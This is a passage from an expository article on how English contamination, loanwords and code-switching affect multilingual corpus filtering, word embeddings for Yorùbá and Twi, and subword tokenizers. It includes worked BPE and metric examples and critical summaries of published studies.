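Savelyev concludes that the bottleneck is how people define the boundary between loanwords and switches, and that the choice of model matters less. His results only partly support this. The letter rule did fail because it had no category for loanwords. But all the systems in the table were scored against the same labels, and their scores range from 0.68 to 0.97, so the choice of model mattered a great deal.

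He applied the fine-tuned model to 331,468 texts, and it labelled 4.9% of them as mixed. This estimate comes from one model trained on one person's judgements, and the 0.966 measures only how well the model learned Savelyev's own boundary. The reported sizes of the training, validation and test sets add up to 3,614, well above 3,076, and the paper does not explain the difference.

The study is also limited as evidence about English because the loans it examines come from Russian. Russian loans in Kazakh are hard to spot partly because the two languages share a script and many speakers are bilingual. English loans are probably hard to spot in Yorùbá and Swahili for similar reasons, since both languages use the Latin alphabet and many of their writers know English. They should be easier to spot in Kazakh, where an English word in Latin letters stands out.

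### How FineWeb2 filters by language

The *FineWeb2* team made two changes for languages where identifiers are unreliable. Earlier builders usually set one minimum confidence for all languages, such as 70% for mC4. *FineWeb2* sets a separate one for each language, using the scores that GlotLID gives to the documents it assigns to that language:

threshold = max{0.3, min{0.9, median − standard deviation}}

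The threshold is one standard deviation below the median confidence score, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9. Russian gets 0.9 because the identifier's confidence scores are nearly always high. For Swahili, half of the documents score below 0.19, so the threshold is 0.3, which removes 64.2% of the documents.

To test such cut-offs, the team trained small models on 30 billion tokens of text filtered at different thresholds, for nine languages. With no threshold, the Swahili model averaged 8.8% on a set of tests where guessing would score 0%. At 0.3 it averaged 10.9%. The highest score was 11.6%, at a threshold of 0.544, which removes 70% of the text. The team describes a threshold around 0.3 as the best for Swahili, and the gap between 10.9% and 11.6% may be noise, because the scores also vary irregularly at lower thresholds. Removing about two thirds of the supposed Swahili text improved the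 scores at both thresholds. For Chinese and Hindi, the formula's threshold fell outside the best range.

The other change uses word lists, an idea that goes back to Caswell and colleagues. For each language, the team listed words that occurred in that language at least about 85% of the time in a multilingual reference corpus. They then calculated a contamination score, the percentage of 10,000 random documents from each language's corpus that contained none of the listed words. The score was above 10% for about a third of 1,900 languages, and the team used the lists to filter those corpora.

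A document needs only one listed word to pass the filter, so text with loanwords or mixed languages can stay in. For example, a Yorùbá post about jazz is kept if it also contains one distinctively Yorùbá word. Nigerian Pidgin was harder to filter because it has few words that English lacks, so the team also kept documents whose web address contained terms such as "pidgin", "naija" or ".ng". This kept pages from the BBC's Pidgin service.

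For three languages, native speakers read 2,000 documents each and marked which ones were really in the language. The filter raised precision, the share of documents in the right language, from 69% to 95% for Bavarian, from 2.1% to 27% for Gilaki, which is spoken in northern Iran, and from 1.75% to 4.1% for Moroccan Arabic. It kept between 89% and 98% of the genuine documents. The team attributes the low precision for Moroccan Arabic to the identifier's training data, which represents the language poorly. The wrongly included documents in these three corpora were probably in German, Persian and Standard Arabic more than in English, since each language has one of these as a much larger relative.

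Word lists can also fail because of borrowing. Caswell and colleagues kept only sentences in which at least 20% of the words were on a list for the language. For Oromo, this raised precision from 5% to 78%. For Chuvash, a Turkic language of Russia with many Russian loanwords, precision fell from 5% to 3%, and the filter rejected more than half of the genuine Chuvash in a test set.

### Filtering out mixed sentences

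Some researchers want no English at all in their text, and they filter sentence by sentence. A common measure is the Code-Mixing Index, which is 0 for a sentence in one language and rises as other languages take up more of it. In the version that Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, use, it is

CMI = 100 × (1 − words in the most frequent language / all counted words)

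Myers-Scotton's Swahili-English sentence *Father yake ana Datsun ya red* ("His father has a red Datsun") has six words. Three are Swahili and the other three are English if the brand name counts as English, so the index is 100 × (1 − 3/6) = 50. Without the name, three of the five words are Swahili and the index is 40.

Issam and colleagues removed every sentence with an index above 5. A single foreign word puts a sentence over that limit if the sentence has fewer than 20 counted words. They were studying how the grammar of one language affects another inside a model, and English mixed into the training text would have made their comparison less clear. In Indonesian alone, they removed about 48 million sentences and kept 64 million.

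Nobody knows how many of the 48 million were real switches. Indonesian has loanwords such as *film* and *internet* that are spelled as in English. As a safeguard, the filter counts a word as Indonesian unless the software assigns another language a confidence of at least 60%. But for words in Latin letters that software is Lingua, and in Savelyev's test about a quarter of the messages that Lingua labeled as mixed were not. That test used whole messages, which should be easier to classify than single words.

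For a controlled experiment the loss hardly matters, because Indonesian has plenty of text left. Smaller languages have too little text to lose that much. Kreutzer and colleagues tried a strong sentence-level language identifier on the worst corpora in their audit. Median precision rose from 13.8% to 43.9%, but recall fell by 77.5%. The Lingala corpus went from 8% to 80% correct, but it shrank from 22,000 sentences to 3,000 and lost half of its genuine Lingala.

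Strict filters are also more likely to remove informal text than formal text. Formal prose, such as scripture or a government notice, passes easily because it seldom mixes languages. Chat messages, reviews and jokes are more likely to contain an English word, a name or an unusual spelling. A strict filter can therefore leave a cleaner corpus, but in a form of the language that few people speak. Builders who delete mixed text can't test later whether a model benefits from it. The *FineWeb2* team published a version of the corpus from before the word-list filter, so other researchers can filter more leniently, but that version also lacks the documents that fell below the confidence threshold.

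## What did foreign words do to the Yorùbá and Twi word embeddings?

Alabi and colleagues estimated that about 135,000 of the 150,000 words in fastText's Yorùbá vocabulary are foreign. They also tested how well the vectors capture meaning in Yorùbá and Twi. The published vectors did badly, and vectors they trained on text they had gathered themselves did much better. Foreign words are one possible cause of the gap, but the two kinds of training text differed in many other ways, so the study can't show how much foreign words contributed.

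fastText belongs to an older kind of language technology. It gives every word one fixed vector, so English "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. Current language models compute a new vector each time a word occurs, using the words around it.

### How fastText learns a word's vector

fastText goes through a corpus word by word and learns to tell each word's real neighbours from words picked at random. Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, set out the method. In the Yorùbá sentence *Mo lọ sí ọjà* ("I went to the market"), *lọ* and *sí* are neighbours of *ọjà* ("market"). For each such pair, the program also picks five random words from the vocabulary, choosing common words more often. It then adjusts its vectors to reduce

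log(1 + e^(−s(w, c))) + Σ log(1 + e^(s(w, n)))

Here w is the word, c is the real neighbour, and the sum runs over the random words n. The score s(w, c) is the sum of the products of matching entries in two vectors, one for w as a word and one for c as a neighbour. A score of 2 adds about 0.13 to the total for a real neighbour and about 2.13 for a random word. Lowering the total therefore raises the scores of real pairs and lowers those of random ones, and words with similar neighbours end up with similar vectors.

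fastText builds the vector for w by adding a vector for the whole word to vectors for every sequence of three to six characters inside it. The three-letter sequences in *dókítà* ("doctor") are *dók*, *ókí*, *kít* and *ítà*, plus two more that include markers for the start and end of the word. This helps with rare words, because "doctors" shares most of its sequences with "doctor". It doesn't help when writers leave out tone marks. If the computer stores each accented letter as one character, *dókítà* and the unmarked *dokita* have no sequences in common.

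By default, fastText's vocabulary includes any word that occurs at least five times in the corpus, whatever its language. If "government" occurs five times in text labelled as Yorùbá, it becomes part of the Yorùbá vocabulary.

Foreign words could easily have entered the larger of the two published Yorùbá sets, which Grave, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) built from Wikipedia and the May 2017 Common Crawl in *Learning Word Vectors for 157 Languages*. They ran a language identifier on each line of the crawl and kept lines of more than 100 characters that it labelled with a confidence of at least 0.8. They had trained the identifier largely on Wikipedia, so it could have learned to label some English as Yorùbá, as may have happened with Dagbani in *FineWeb2*.

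English lines can affect the vectors of Yorùbá words on other lines, even though they don't change which words appear near those words. Without its tone mark, *fún* ("for") is spelled like English "fun", so both words share one vector. FastText also trains each word against randomly drawn words. If most of the corpus is English, most of those random words are too, and training does less to separate Yorùbá words from one another. Alabi and colleagues did not measure either effect.

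### The vocabulary count

Alabi and colleagues estimated how many entries were foreign by running the language identifier langdetect on each word. Because langdetect does not support Yorùbá, they counted a word as Yorùbá if the program could not identify it. They called the result a rough estimate, and it is probably too high. Identifiers do poorly on single words, and a Yorùbá word that langdetect mistook for Vietnamese, which also uses accents and dots below letters, would count as foreign.

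The published Twi vocabulary was instead too small, with only 935 words that fastText had learned from the tiny Twi Wikipedia. There was no Twi set from Common Crawl.

If the Yorùbá estimate is right, deleting the foreign entries would leave about 15,000 words, close to the 12,268 in the smallest vocabulary the researchers built themselves. Deleting them would hardly change the test scores below, because the test compares only the vectors of the two words in each pair. Any harm from the foreign text must therefore have happened during training.

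### The word-similarity test

The test uses wordsim-353, a list of 353 English word pairs that people rated for similarity or relatedness from 0 to 10. Three native speakers translated all the pairs into Yorùbá. For Twi, the researchers kept 274 pairs and dropped those with words that need a longer phrase in Twi. They reused the English ratings except where a rating clearly did not fit the translated pair, as with "soap" and "opera" in Twi. Some different English words have the same translation, such as "money" and "currency", which are both *sika* in Twi and so have identical vectors.

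A good set of vectors should give related words a high cosine similarity. Spearman correlation measures this by ranking the pairs twice, once by human rating and once by cosine similarity, and comparing the ranks. With n pairs, no ties, and d the difference between a pair's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

If people rank four pairs 1, 2, 3, 4 and the vectors rank them 2, 1, 3, 4, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A ρ of 1 means the two orders are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

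Alabi and colleagues compared the published vectors with their own fastText vectors, trained on three collections they call curated. The smallest collection is clean and has about 1.6 million tokens of Yorùbá and 735,000 of Twi, with all the Twi text taken from the Bible. The second adds some noisy text from BBC Yorùbá news and the Twi Wikipedia. The largest contains all the text they could find.

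| Training text | Yorùbá words | Yorùbá score | Twi words | Twi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (published) | 21,730 | 0.136 | 935 | 0.143 |
| Common Crawl and Wikipedia (published) | 151,125 | 0.073 | none | none |
| Curated, small and clean | 12,268 | 0.322 | 9,923 | 0.354 |
| Curated, small with some noisy text | 17,492 | 0.302 | 18,494 | 0.388 |
| Curated, large | 44,560 | 0.391 | 47,134 | 0.386 |

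The reported English scores are 0.67 for vectors trained on Wikipedia and 0.78 when the training text also included Common Crawl. Including the crawl was associated with a higher score in English but a lower one in Yorùbá.

Small differences in the table mean little, because with 353 pairs the correlation between two unrelated rankings would often differ from zero by 0.05 and sometimes by 0.1. The Yorùbá score of 0.073 is about what vectors with no information about meaning could get by chance. All the curated sets score clearly higher than that, but the gaps between 0.322 and 0.302 for Yorùbá and between 0.388 and 0.386 for Twi are well within the noise.

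### Other differences between the corpora

Crawled text can improve word embeddings. Grave and colleagues tested their vectors in ten languages on analogies such as "Paris is to France as Berlin is to what?". Adding Common Crawl raised accuracy from 16.1% to 32.1% in Hindi and from 46.8% to 70.3% in Finnish, but slightly lowered it in German, French and Spanish. The crawl supplied about 1.9 billion Hindi tokens, compared with 40 million from Wikipedia. The test did not include Yorùbá, which had far less real text on the web to make up for the errors.

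The training method may also explain part of the drop from 0.136 to 0.073. The published Wikipedia vectors and the curated ones both come from the procedure described above, but Grave and colleagues used a variant that predicts a word from the average of its neighbours. The published and curated vectors were also trained with different settings, which makes them harder to compare.

Alabi and colleagues use "noisy" mainly to describe Yorùbá text with missing or wrong tone marks, so adding BBC Yorùbá news tests tone marks more than English words. The result also depended on the method. With the news added, the fastText score fell from 0.322 to 0.302, while the score for Character Word Embedding, which learns one or more vectors for each letter, rose from 0.263 to 0.345.

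The best Yorùbá score came from the largest collection, which includes all the available noisy text, but that text makes up only about 7% of the tokens. Most of the rest is JW300, a collection of Jehovah's Witnesses texts that native speakers judged clean and fully marked with diacritics. The result suggests that a lot of good text outweighs a little bad text, but it is weak evidence about a corpus that is mostly foreign.

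The Twi results are even weaker evidence against including English. The Twi Wikipedia contained a good number of English words, yet the fastText score rose from 0.354 to 0.388 when the researchers added it to the training data. They attribute the rise partly to Wikipedia doubling the vocabulary, but the vocabulary grew by 8,571 words and the Twi Wikipedia has only 5,820 tokens, so it can't have supplied them all. Some training setting, such as the minimum number of times a word must occur, probably changed as well.

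Adding millions of tokens from Jehovah's Witnesses publications then did not change the Twi score with fastText. The researchers attributed this to mixed dialects and inconsistent spelling. The Bible text was mainly in the Asante dialect and the new text mainly in Akuapem, which spells many words differently. With Character Word Embedding, the same addition lowered the score from 0.437 to 0.377. Only this second result supports the study's conclusion that 742,000 selected Twi tokens produce better embeddings than 16 million noisy ones.

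### Multilingual BERT

Alabi and colleagues also tested multilingual BERT, a newer kind of model that, unlike fastText, computes a vector for each word in context. Google had pretrained it on text in about 100 languages, including Yorùbá but not Twi. The researchers marked every person, place, organisation and date in 26,000 tokens of Yorùbá news and fine-tuned the model to find them.

The model scored an F1 of 27.1, against 66.2 in the same experiment in English. On names of people it scored only 5.7. When the researchers continued pretraining it on their Yorùbá corpus before fine-tuning, its overall F1 rose to 56.4. Also replacing its multilingual vocabulary with a Yorùbá one raised the F1 to 60.1.

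The multilingual BERT results come closer than the fastText results to separating the effect of a foreign vocabulary from the effect of too little good text. Extra Yorùbá text added 29.3 points, and the new vocabulary added another 3.7. Multilingual BERT uses subwords, so the new vocabulary changed both which languages were covered and how the model split Yorùbá words. Still, the model's main problem seems to have been how little Yorùbá it had learned, and the foreign entries in its vocabulary mattered much less.

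### Later tests of the Yorùbá vectors

The closest test of foreign text came a year later, in *The Challenge of Diacritics in Yorùbá Embeddings* (Adewumi, Liwicki and Liwicki, 2020). They found English, French and vulgar content in the Yorùbá Wikipedia, cleaned it by hand, which reduced the file from 1.2 gigabytes to 182 megabytes, and trained vectors on both versions. The cleaned version scored higher, but they did not publish the original's score, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The cleaning also removed more than foreign words, so the improvement may not be due to their removal alone.

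On a slightly corrected version of the Yorùbá test, Adewumi and colleagues' fastText-style vectors scored 0.448 when trained on the cleaned Wikipedia and 0.387 when trained on Alabi and colleagues' large curated collection. The published Common Crawl vectors scored 0.097, so a second group of researchers also found that they performed poorly. But the ranking of the other two reversed when Adewumi and colleagues trained without character sequences, with 0.244 for Wikipedia and 0.378 for the curated collection. The cleaned Wikipedia still produced a vocabulary of 275,356 entries, so much of what remained was probably not Yorùbá.

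Their most striking result is less reliable. They removed all tone marks from the cleaned Wikipedia, got scores of 0.90 and 0.60 depending on the method, and concluded that Yorùbá vectors work better without the marks. But they tested these vectors on word pairs that still had the marks, so most of the test words would have had no vector. Scores of exactly 0.90 and 0.60 are possible with only five usable pairs.

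Abioye and Ge (2025), in *Edeflip*, tested a different task, translating single English words into Yorùbá. They rotated the English vectors to line up with the Yorùbá ones, using 3,693 known translations, and took the nearest Yorùbá entry to each English word as its translation. Foreign entries can directly cause errors here, because every entry is a possible answer. The nearest entry was correct for 10.6% of test words with the published Wikipedia vectors and 6.9% with the curated ones. When they first centred and rescaled both sets, the figures were 12.4% and 19.4%.

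The curated vectors therefore did better only after that adjustment, and their lead was only about 11 of the 161 test words. The score on the same task between English and Spanish has reached 77.4%. Abioye and Ge suggest that the Wikipedia vectors did better before the adjustment because the English vectors also came partly from Wikipedia. They did not test the Common Crawl set, which had far more foreign entries.

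### Newer audits

In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) automatically cleaned every non-English edition of Wikipedia. The Yorùbá edition lost almost 60% of its 33,819 documents as exact duplicates, many of which contained only the word for "reference". At sorting sentences by topic, a small Yorùbá model scored 0.70 when trained on the original text, 0.69 when trained on the cleaned text, and 0.52 when trained on a random sample the same size as the cleaned text. The duplicates had made the edition larger without making the model noticeably better at this task.

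This audit does not measure English. Tatariya and colleagues removed text in the wrong script, which does not catch English in Yorùbá text because both languages use the Latin alphabet. They tried a filter for English, but it also removed genuine text in creoles and pidgins, including Nigerian Pidgin.

Little work has followed up on the vocabulary count. *AfroScope* (2026), a project on identifying African languages, still cites the original study for the claim that many fastText embeddings contain words from the wrong language. Other problems that Alabi and colleagues described persist. *The ÌròyìnSpeech Text Corpus* (2026) reports that most Yorùbá text in circulation still has no tone marks or only some of them, and offers 275,897 hand-checked tokens to balance training sets dominated by scripture. *Yo-ByT5* (2026) cites a count from a corpus of about a million words in which 32% of unmarked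 word forms had two or more possible readings. Twi text also remains scarce. The training data for *AfriqueLLM* (2026) includes about 10.6 million tokens of Twi from *FineWeb2*, while the developers capped English at 1 billion tokens.

*WaxalNet* (2026), a study of speech recognition, notes that modern spoken Yorùbá often borrows from English and Pidgin. The word-similarity test uses isolated words, so embeddings could score well on it and still handle such speech badly.

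Researchers now have less reason to use fixed vectors. In *Natural Language Processing for African Languages*, Adelani (2022) retrained fastText on cleaner text for 21 African languages because the published vectors were poor or missing. He also compared a system built on fixed vectors with the multilingual model XLM-R at finding names in text. With 500 labelled sentences, XLM-R led by 71.7 to 52.8 in Twi, which was missing from its pretraining data, and by 61.3 to 52.8 in Yorùbá. With 4,000 sentences, its lead shrank to 1.9 points in Twi and 6.1 in Yorùbá. XLM-R and its successors use subword vocabularies in which many pieces occur in both English and Yorùbá, so nobody can audit these vocabularies by labelling each entry with one language.

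## How does English affect the vocabulary of a subword tokenizer?

A subword vocabulary has a fixed size, usually between 30,000 and 250,000 tokens. Most tokenizers fill it with strings that occur often in their training text. If that text is mostly English, English words take up most of the vocabulary and the tokenizer splits words in other languages into pieces. Developers choose this text separately from the model's training text, so researchers can change one while holding the other fixed. They agree that a tokenizer trained only on English works poorly for other languages, but disagree on whether a low-resource language benefits from a larger share of the tokenizer's training text.

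### Byte-pair encoding on a toy corpus

The most widely used method for building a subword vocabulary is byte-pair encoding (BPE). It works as follows:

1. Split every word into single characters or bytes. These form the starting vocabulary.
2. Count how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs inside words.
3. Join the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it occurs, and add that token to the vocabulary.
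4. Count again and repeat until the vocabulary reaches a size chosen in advance.

To tokenize new text, the program splits it into characters and applies the same merges in the order it learned them.

Suppose a corpus has 200 English words and 10 Swahili ones. The English words are *the* (110 times), *that* (50) and *water* (40). The Swahili words are *watu*, "people" (7 times), and *maji*, "water" (3). The tokenizer starts with the ten letters in these words and can make seven merges.

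In the first count, the pair *t* and *h* occurs 160 times, 110 in *the* and 50 in *that*. No other pair is as common, so the first merge creates *th*. The pair *th* and *e* then occurs 110 times, more often than *a* and *t* (97), so the second merge creates *the*. The table shows all seven merges, with the count of each pair in brackets. The last column shows the merges with 20 times as much Swahili (140 *watu* and 60 *maji*), so that the two languages are equally represented.

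| Merge | English 20 to 1 | English 1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | t + h (160) | a + t (230) |
| 2 | th + e (110) | w + at (180) |
| 3 | a + t (97) | t + h (160) |
| 4 | th + at (50) | wat + u (140) |
| 5 | w + at (47) | th + e (110) |
| 6 | e + r (40) | m + a (60) |
| 7 | wat + er (40) | j + i (60) |

Some of the last merges involve ties, but breaking them differently would not change the number of pieces in any word.

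At an English-to-Swahili ratio of 20 to 1, all three English words are single tokens. *Watu* is split into *wat* and *u*, using a piece that exists only because of *water*, and *maji* is split into its four letters. Swahili needs 26 tokens for ten words, or 2.6 per word, while English needs 1.0. At 1 to 1, *watu* is a single token and *maji* has two pieces, so Swahili needs 1.3 tokens per word. Because the vocabulary size is fixed, the pieces added for Swahili displace English ones, and English rises to 1.65 tokens per word, with *that* now taking two tokens and *water* three.

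A real vocabulary has room for many thousands of merges, so it includes the most common Swahili words. Among less frequent words, it can include an obscure English word but leave out an ordinary Swahili one.

### What the extra tokens cost

Tokenizer researchers call the number of tokens per word *fertility*. Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, so at the toy corpus's 2.6 tokens per word, a Swahili text costs 2.6 times as much as an English text with the same number of words. It also takes longer to generate. A model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. A window of 2,048 tokens would hold 2,048 words of the toy English but only about 790 of the toy Swahili. In training, a million tokens of Swahili cover about 385,000 words at 2.6 tokens per word and 769,000 at 1.3, so doubling the fertility halves the amount of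 text the model trains on for the same amount of computation.

Gaps in real tokenizers are smaller but still large. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (Purason, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 models averages 4.86 bytes per token in English but 2.64 in Estonian on the same sentences in translation. *Parallel Tokenizers* (Al Kautsar and Koto, 2025) reports 1.65 tokens per Swahili word with a tokenizer shared by 13 languages and 1.38 with one trained on Swahili alone. The gap can be larger for languages in non-Latin scripts. A Tamil letter takes three bytes, so a tokenizer trained without Tamil text may need three tokens for one letter.

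How a tokenizer splits a string also affects a model's predictions. Meister (2026) summarises the earlier evidence in *TokEval*, a toolkit for evaluating tokenizers. Lesci and colleagues (2025) found that giving a string its own token can make a model assign it up to 17 times the probability it would have as two tokens. Rust and colleagues (2021) replaced multilingual tokenizers with single-language ones and got better results on nearly all tasks and languages. But Ali and colleagues (2024) found that fertility did not reliably predict how well a model performs, so fewer tokens do not guarantee a better model.

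### Varying the English percentage for translation

Zhang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is Neural Machine Translation to Language Imbalance*, tested how much the balance of languages in a tokenizer's training data affects translation between English and seven other languages. Each tokenizer learned only 5,000 entries from 2 million sentences. The researchers varied the share of English sentences from 0% to 100% and kept the translation system's training data the same. They mainly used an algorithm other than BPE, but BPE gave very similar results.

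Translation quality was surprisingly stable. Scores for Tagalog, Icelandic, Danish and Indonesian, which all use the Latin alphabet, barely moved until English made up 99.999% of the data, leaving only 20 sentences in the other language. Even then, quality fell only for translation into Icelandic and Danish. Quality fell sooner for languages in other scripts, at 90% English for translation into Chinese and 99.9% for translation into Greek and Tamil. The Tamil result means little, because that system scored only 1.9 out of 100 before the drop.

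Zhang and colleagues expected translation to get worse in the same way when they cut the percentage of English, but it didn't. With 20 English sentences among 2 million Chinese ones, translation still scored 17.7 from English to Chinese and 25.5 from Chinese to English, because 2.6% of the characters in the Chinese text were English letters. When the researchers deleted those letters, the scores fell to 0.2 and 0.1. The English that contaminates low-resource corpora therefore ensures that almost any tokenizer learns some English. Tamil and Yorùbá don't benefit in this way, because English text contains very little of either.

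In 12 of the 14 translation directions, the best score came at between 10% and 90% English. Zhang and colleagues recommended training tokenizers on equal amounts of each language, although the correlation between balance and quality was moderate (0.38). Changing the language balance of the system's own training data changed average scores by up to 1.4 points, compared with 0.4 for the tokenizer's data.

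### An English-only tokenizer in a language model

The largest controlled study so far is Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*. They trained 123 language models with 54 tokenizers. The models in the main comparison differed only in their tokenizer, and each had 1.27 billion parameters and a vocabulary of about 128,000 entries. Measured in bytes, their 25-gigabyte training mixture was 36.9% English web text, 33.4% text in 30 other languages, 16.1% mathematics and 13.6% computer code. Russian had 4.521 gigabytes, 266 times as much as Tamil, which had 0.017.

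The study scores models in bits per byte, which can be compared across tokenizers, unlike perplexity. The score is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability a model gives a text, divided by the text's length in bytes, and lower is better. For example, a 100-byte sentence with a probability of 2⁻⁸⁰ scores 0.8. The test text was a set of sentences translated into each language.

Most of the tokenizers were trained on the same mix of languages as the models. Meister and colleagues tested 25 changes one at a time, and training the tokenizer on English alone did the most damage. It raised the average loss over the 31 languages by 0.039 bits per byte, about 33 times the variation between runs that differ only in their random starting point. For a 160-byte sentence, that adds about six bits, making the sentence roughly 70 times less probable. Training the tokenizer on the six languages with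 the most data raised the loss about half as much.

Part of the harm comes from the model training on less text in the affected languages. The training program cut documents that did not fit into the space left in a sequence, and discarded between 30% and 44% of the text drawn from the mixture. The loss for each language depended on the tokenizer. With the English-only tokenizer, Tamil fell from about 0.07% of the drawn text to about 0.04% of the bytes used in training, a 41% drop, probably because its documents had become very long sequences of tokens. When a tokenizer's training data left out a language, the model typically trained on about 18% less text in that language than with a tokenizer that covered it.

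Leaving a language out of the tokenizer's data raised its bits per byte in all 31 cases. The increase was largest for Chinese (0.264), followed by Korean (0.088), so script matters as well as the amount of data. Across the 54 tokenizers, scores varied more for languages with less training text, but this effect could not be fully separated from that of script.

Sharing a vocabulary did not measurably hurt English. When Meister and colleagues replaced a tokenizer trained on the six largest languages with one trained on all 31, scores improved for 30 languages, and the change for English was smaller than the variation between runs. English has so many frequent words that, unlike in the toy corpus, losing some of the rarer ones hardly matters.

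### More tokenizer data for small languages

Meister and colleagues tried two ways of giving small languages more of the tokenizer's data, as the toy corpus suggests doing, and both made those languages' scores worse. In five comparisons they gave the 30 non-English languages equal weight, and the scores of the 15 smallest languages got worse by 0.003 to 0.018 bits per byte. They also reversed the proportions, so that Tamil got the most tokenizer data. Tamil then needed only 38% as many tokens per word as before, but its score got worse by 0.267, more than any other language's.

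Fewer tokens per word also mean fewer Tamil tokens to learn from in the same text, but this was not the main cause. The gap was still 0.233 when the researchers adjusted the training mixture to keep the number of Tamil tokens constant. Repetition explained more, because the models read their training data two to three times, and using enough fresh text to avoid repeats cut the damage to Tamil by about half, to 0.139. The researchers suspect that long, specific tokens appear in too few different contexts, so a model that rereads those contexts memorises them. But rarely seen tokens accounted for at most 13.6% of the damage, so this explanation is incomplete.

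This result seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues' advice to balance the languages. The difference may come from vocabulary size. With 5,000 entries, almost every token is common enough to learn well. A vocabulary of 128,000 has room for thousands of long Tamil tokens, and 17 megabytes of Tamil text may be too little for a model to learn them. Meister and colleagues tested one training recipe at one size, mostly with a single run per tokenizer, and say that rebalancing could help elsewhere. They recommend starting with the same language proportions in the tokenizer's training data as in the model's.

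Their results also weaken the case for using tokens per word as a target. On average over the 31 languages, tokenizers that packed more text into each token were associated with better scores, but in Tamil they were associated with worse ones.

### Tokens that two languages share

In a shared vocabulary, a string that occurs in two languages usually has the same token and embedding in both. Many such strings are numbers, punctuation, names or loanwords, which mean the same thing in either language. If "internet" appears in both English and Indonesian sentences, its vector links the two languages, and the words around it may end up with similar vectors. Other strings match by coincidence, such as Swahili *wake*, which means "his" or "her", so English sentences containing "wake" don't help a model learn the Swahili word.

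Accidental matches seem to do less harm than one might expect. In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) trained models on pairs of languages and controlled which tokens the two shared and how similar the meanings of those tokens were. With every kind of overlap, the embeddings captured relationships in meaning between the languages, and they did so much more weakly when the vocabularies were separate. Models with overlap also did better on cross-lingual transfer in inference and question answering, and transfer generally improved as the overlap grew. This is likely because a language model, unlike the fastText vectors tested on Yorùbá, can use the rest of the sentence, which usually shows which meaning applies.

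Which tokens the languages share matters more than how many. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) treats English as two languages by giving a second copy of it separate tokens, then merges some of the tokens back. Sharing only the most frequent 2% of tokens gave a score of 59.9% for generalisation between the copies, and sharing 64% gave 89.0%. When two sets of shared tokens were the same size, the one with more frequent tokens did better. This is a best case, because two copies of English have identical grammar and meanings. The paper also finds that the partial overlap between real languages falls well short of full merging.

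*Beyond Literal Token Overlap* (Hämmerl, Limisiewicz and colleagues, 2025) points out that transfer can also work well between languages in different scripts, even when they share few tokens. For such pairs, a measure of how well their tokens can be aligned predicts a model's multilingual ability much better than a count of identical tokens does.

Contaminated corpora also distort counts of identical tokens. The Jaccard index, a common measure of overlap, divides the number of tokens found in both languages by the number found in either. If English text uses 50,000 different tokens and Swahili text uses 30,000, with 20,000 in common, the index is 20,000 / 60,000, or 0.33. *One Form to Transfer Them All* (2026) notes that code-switched lines add tokens from one language to the other's count. English sentences in a Swahili corpus therefore make Swahili look more similar to English than it is.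 The paper gives less weight to tokens that are rare in one of the languages and samples equal amounts of text from each.

There is less evidence that shared tokens cause confusion. Al Kautsar and Koto describe false cognates (words that look alike but differ in meaning) as a weakness of shared tokenizers, and they designed an alternative partly for this reason. Their experiments change several things at once, so they don't show how much false cognates harm a model.

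### Covering more languages from the start

A developer can also train the tokenizer on more languages than the model will mainly learn, so that someone else can add those languages later. Abagyan, Salamanca and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Tokenizer To Rule Them All* on 62 languages in three groups: European, Asian, and Middle Eastern and Indic. For each group, they pretrained two versions of a model with 3.3 billion parameters on a mixture that was 55% English. One version used a tokenizer trained only on the group's languages, and the other used a "universal" tokenizer trained on all 62. They then trained both versions further on all the languages.

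Another language model compared the answers with reference answers, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the trained model won. In languages outside the main group, the universal tokenizer raised the score from 17.6% to 37.4% for the European model, from 11.7% to 29.5% for the Asian one and from 22.8% to 41.8% for the third. In the main languages, the average difference was 0.3 points. The European model with the universal tokenizer needed 300 steps of further training to reach a level in the added languages that the other version reached after 2,500.

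The tokenizer explains only part of the gain, because Abagyan and colleagues also moved 5% of the universal versions' pretraining mixture from English to the added languages. Without this change, the European model gained 12.8 points rather than 19.9. For seven languages that neither the tokenizer nor the pretraining had covered, the average gain was only 2 points.

The universal tokenizer also needs a large vocabulary. At 100,000 and 175,000 entries, it did worse on the main languages than the specialised one, and it caught up only at 250,000. Giving every language equal weight in the tokenizer's data worked less well than a scheme that also considered how much text each language had, which fits the findings of Meister and colleagues.

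Another of their findings looks less compatible. For 183 languages absent from the model's training text, tokenizers trained on a much wider range of languages raised bits per byte by 0.20 to 0.42. But those models received no further training in the added languages. A token is of little use until the model has seen it in context, so wide coverage helps only if training continues in those languages.

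### Changing the tokenizer of an existing model

Most people who work on low-resource languages start from a model with an English-heavy tokenizer. They usually extend the tokenizer by training a second one on the new language and appending the tokens that the first one lacks. Purason and colleagues show why some of the added tokens are useless. If the old tokenizer splits *information* into *inform* and *ation*, adding *infor* and *mation* changes nothing, because the old merges still run first. On average over 70 languages, 4% to 10% of the tokens added this way could not be produced by any sequence of merges.

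Their alternative is to continue BPE from where the old tokenizer stopped, using text in the new language. In the toy example, the 20-to-1 tokenizer would need four more merges on Swahili text, one to complete *watu* and three to complete *maji*. Swahili would then need one token per word, as English already does.

Purason and colleagues adapted two small Llama models to Estonian by replacing 16,000 tokens that rarely occur in English or Estonian text with 16,000 Estonian ones. Estonian went from 2.64 to 4.46 bytes per token, while English stayed at 4.86. The 24 billion characters of training text, half English and half Estonian, came to 5.3 billion tokens instead of 7.2 billion, and training took 26% less time.

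The new tokenizer did not improve quality. The smaller model performed about the same with either tokenizer. The larger one was slightly worse at translating into Estonian with the new tokenizer, and its score on an Estonian reading test fell from 52.9% to 48.7%, although the margins of error overlap. For Estonian, the new tokenizer mainly saves money. Deleting up to 62.5% of the vocabulary of a larger Llama model also did not noticeably hurt its English or Estonian.

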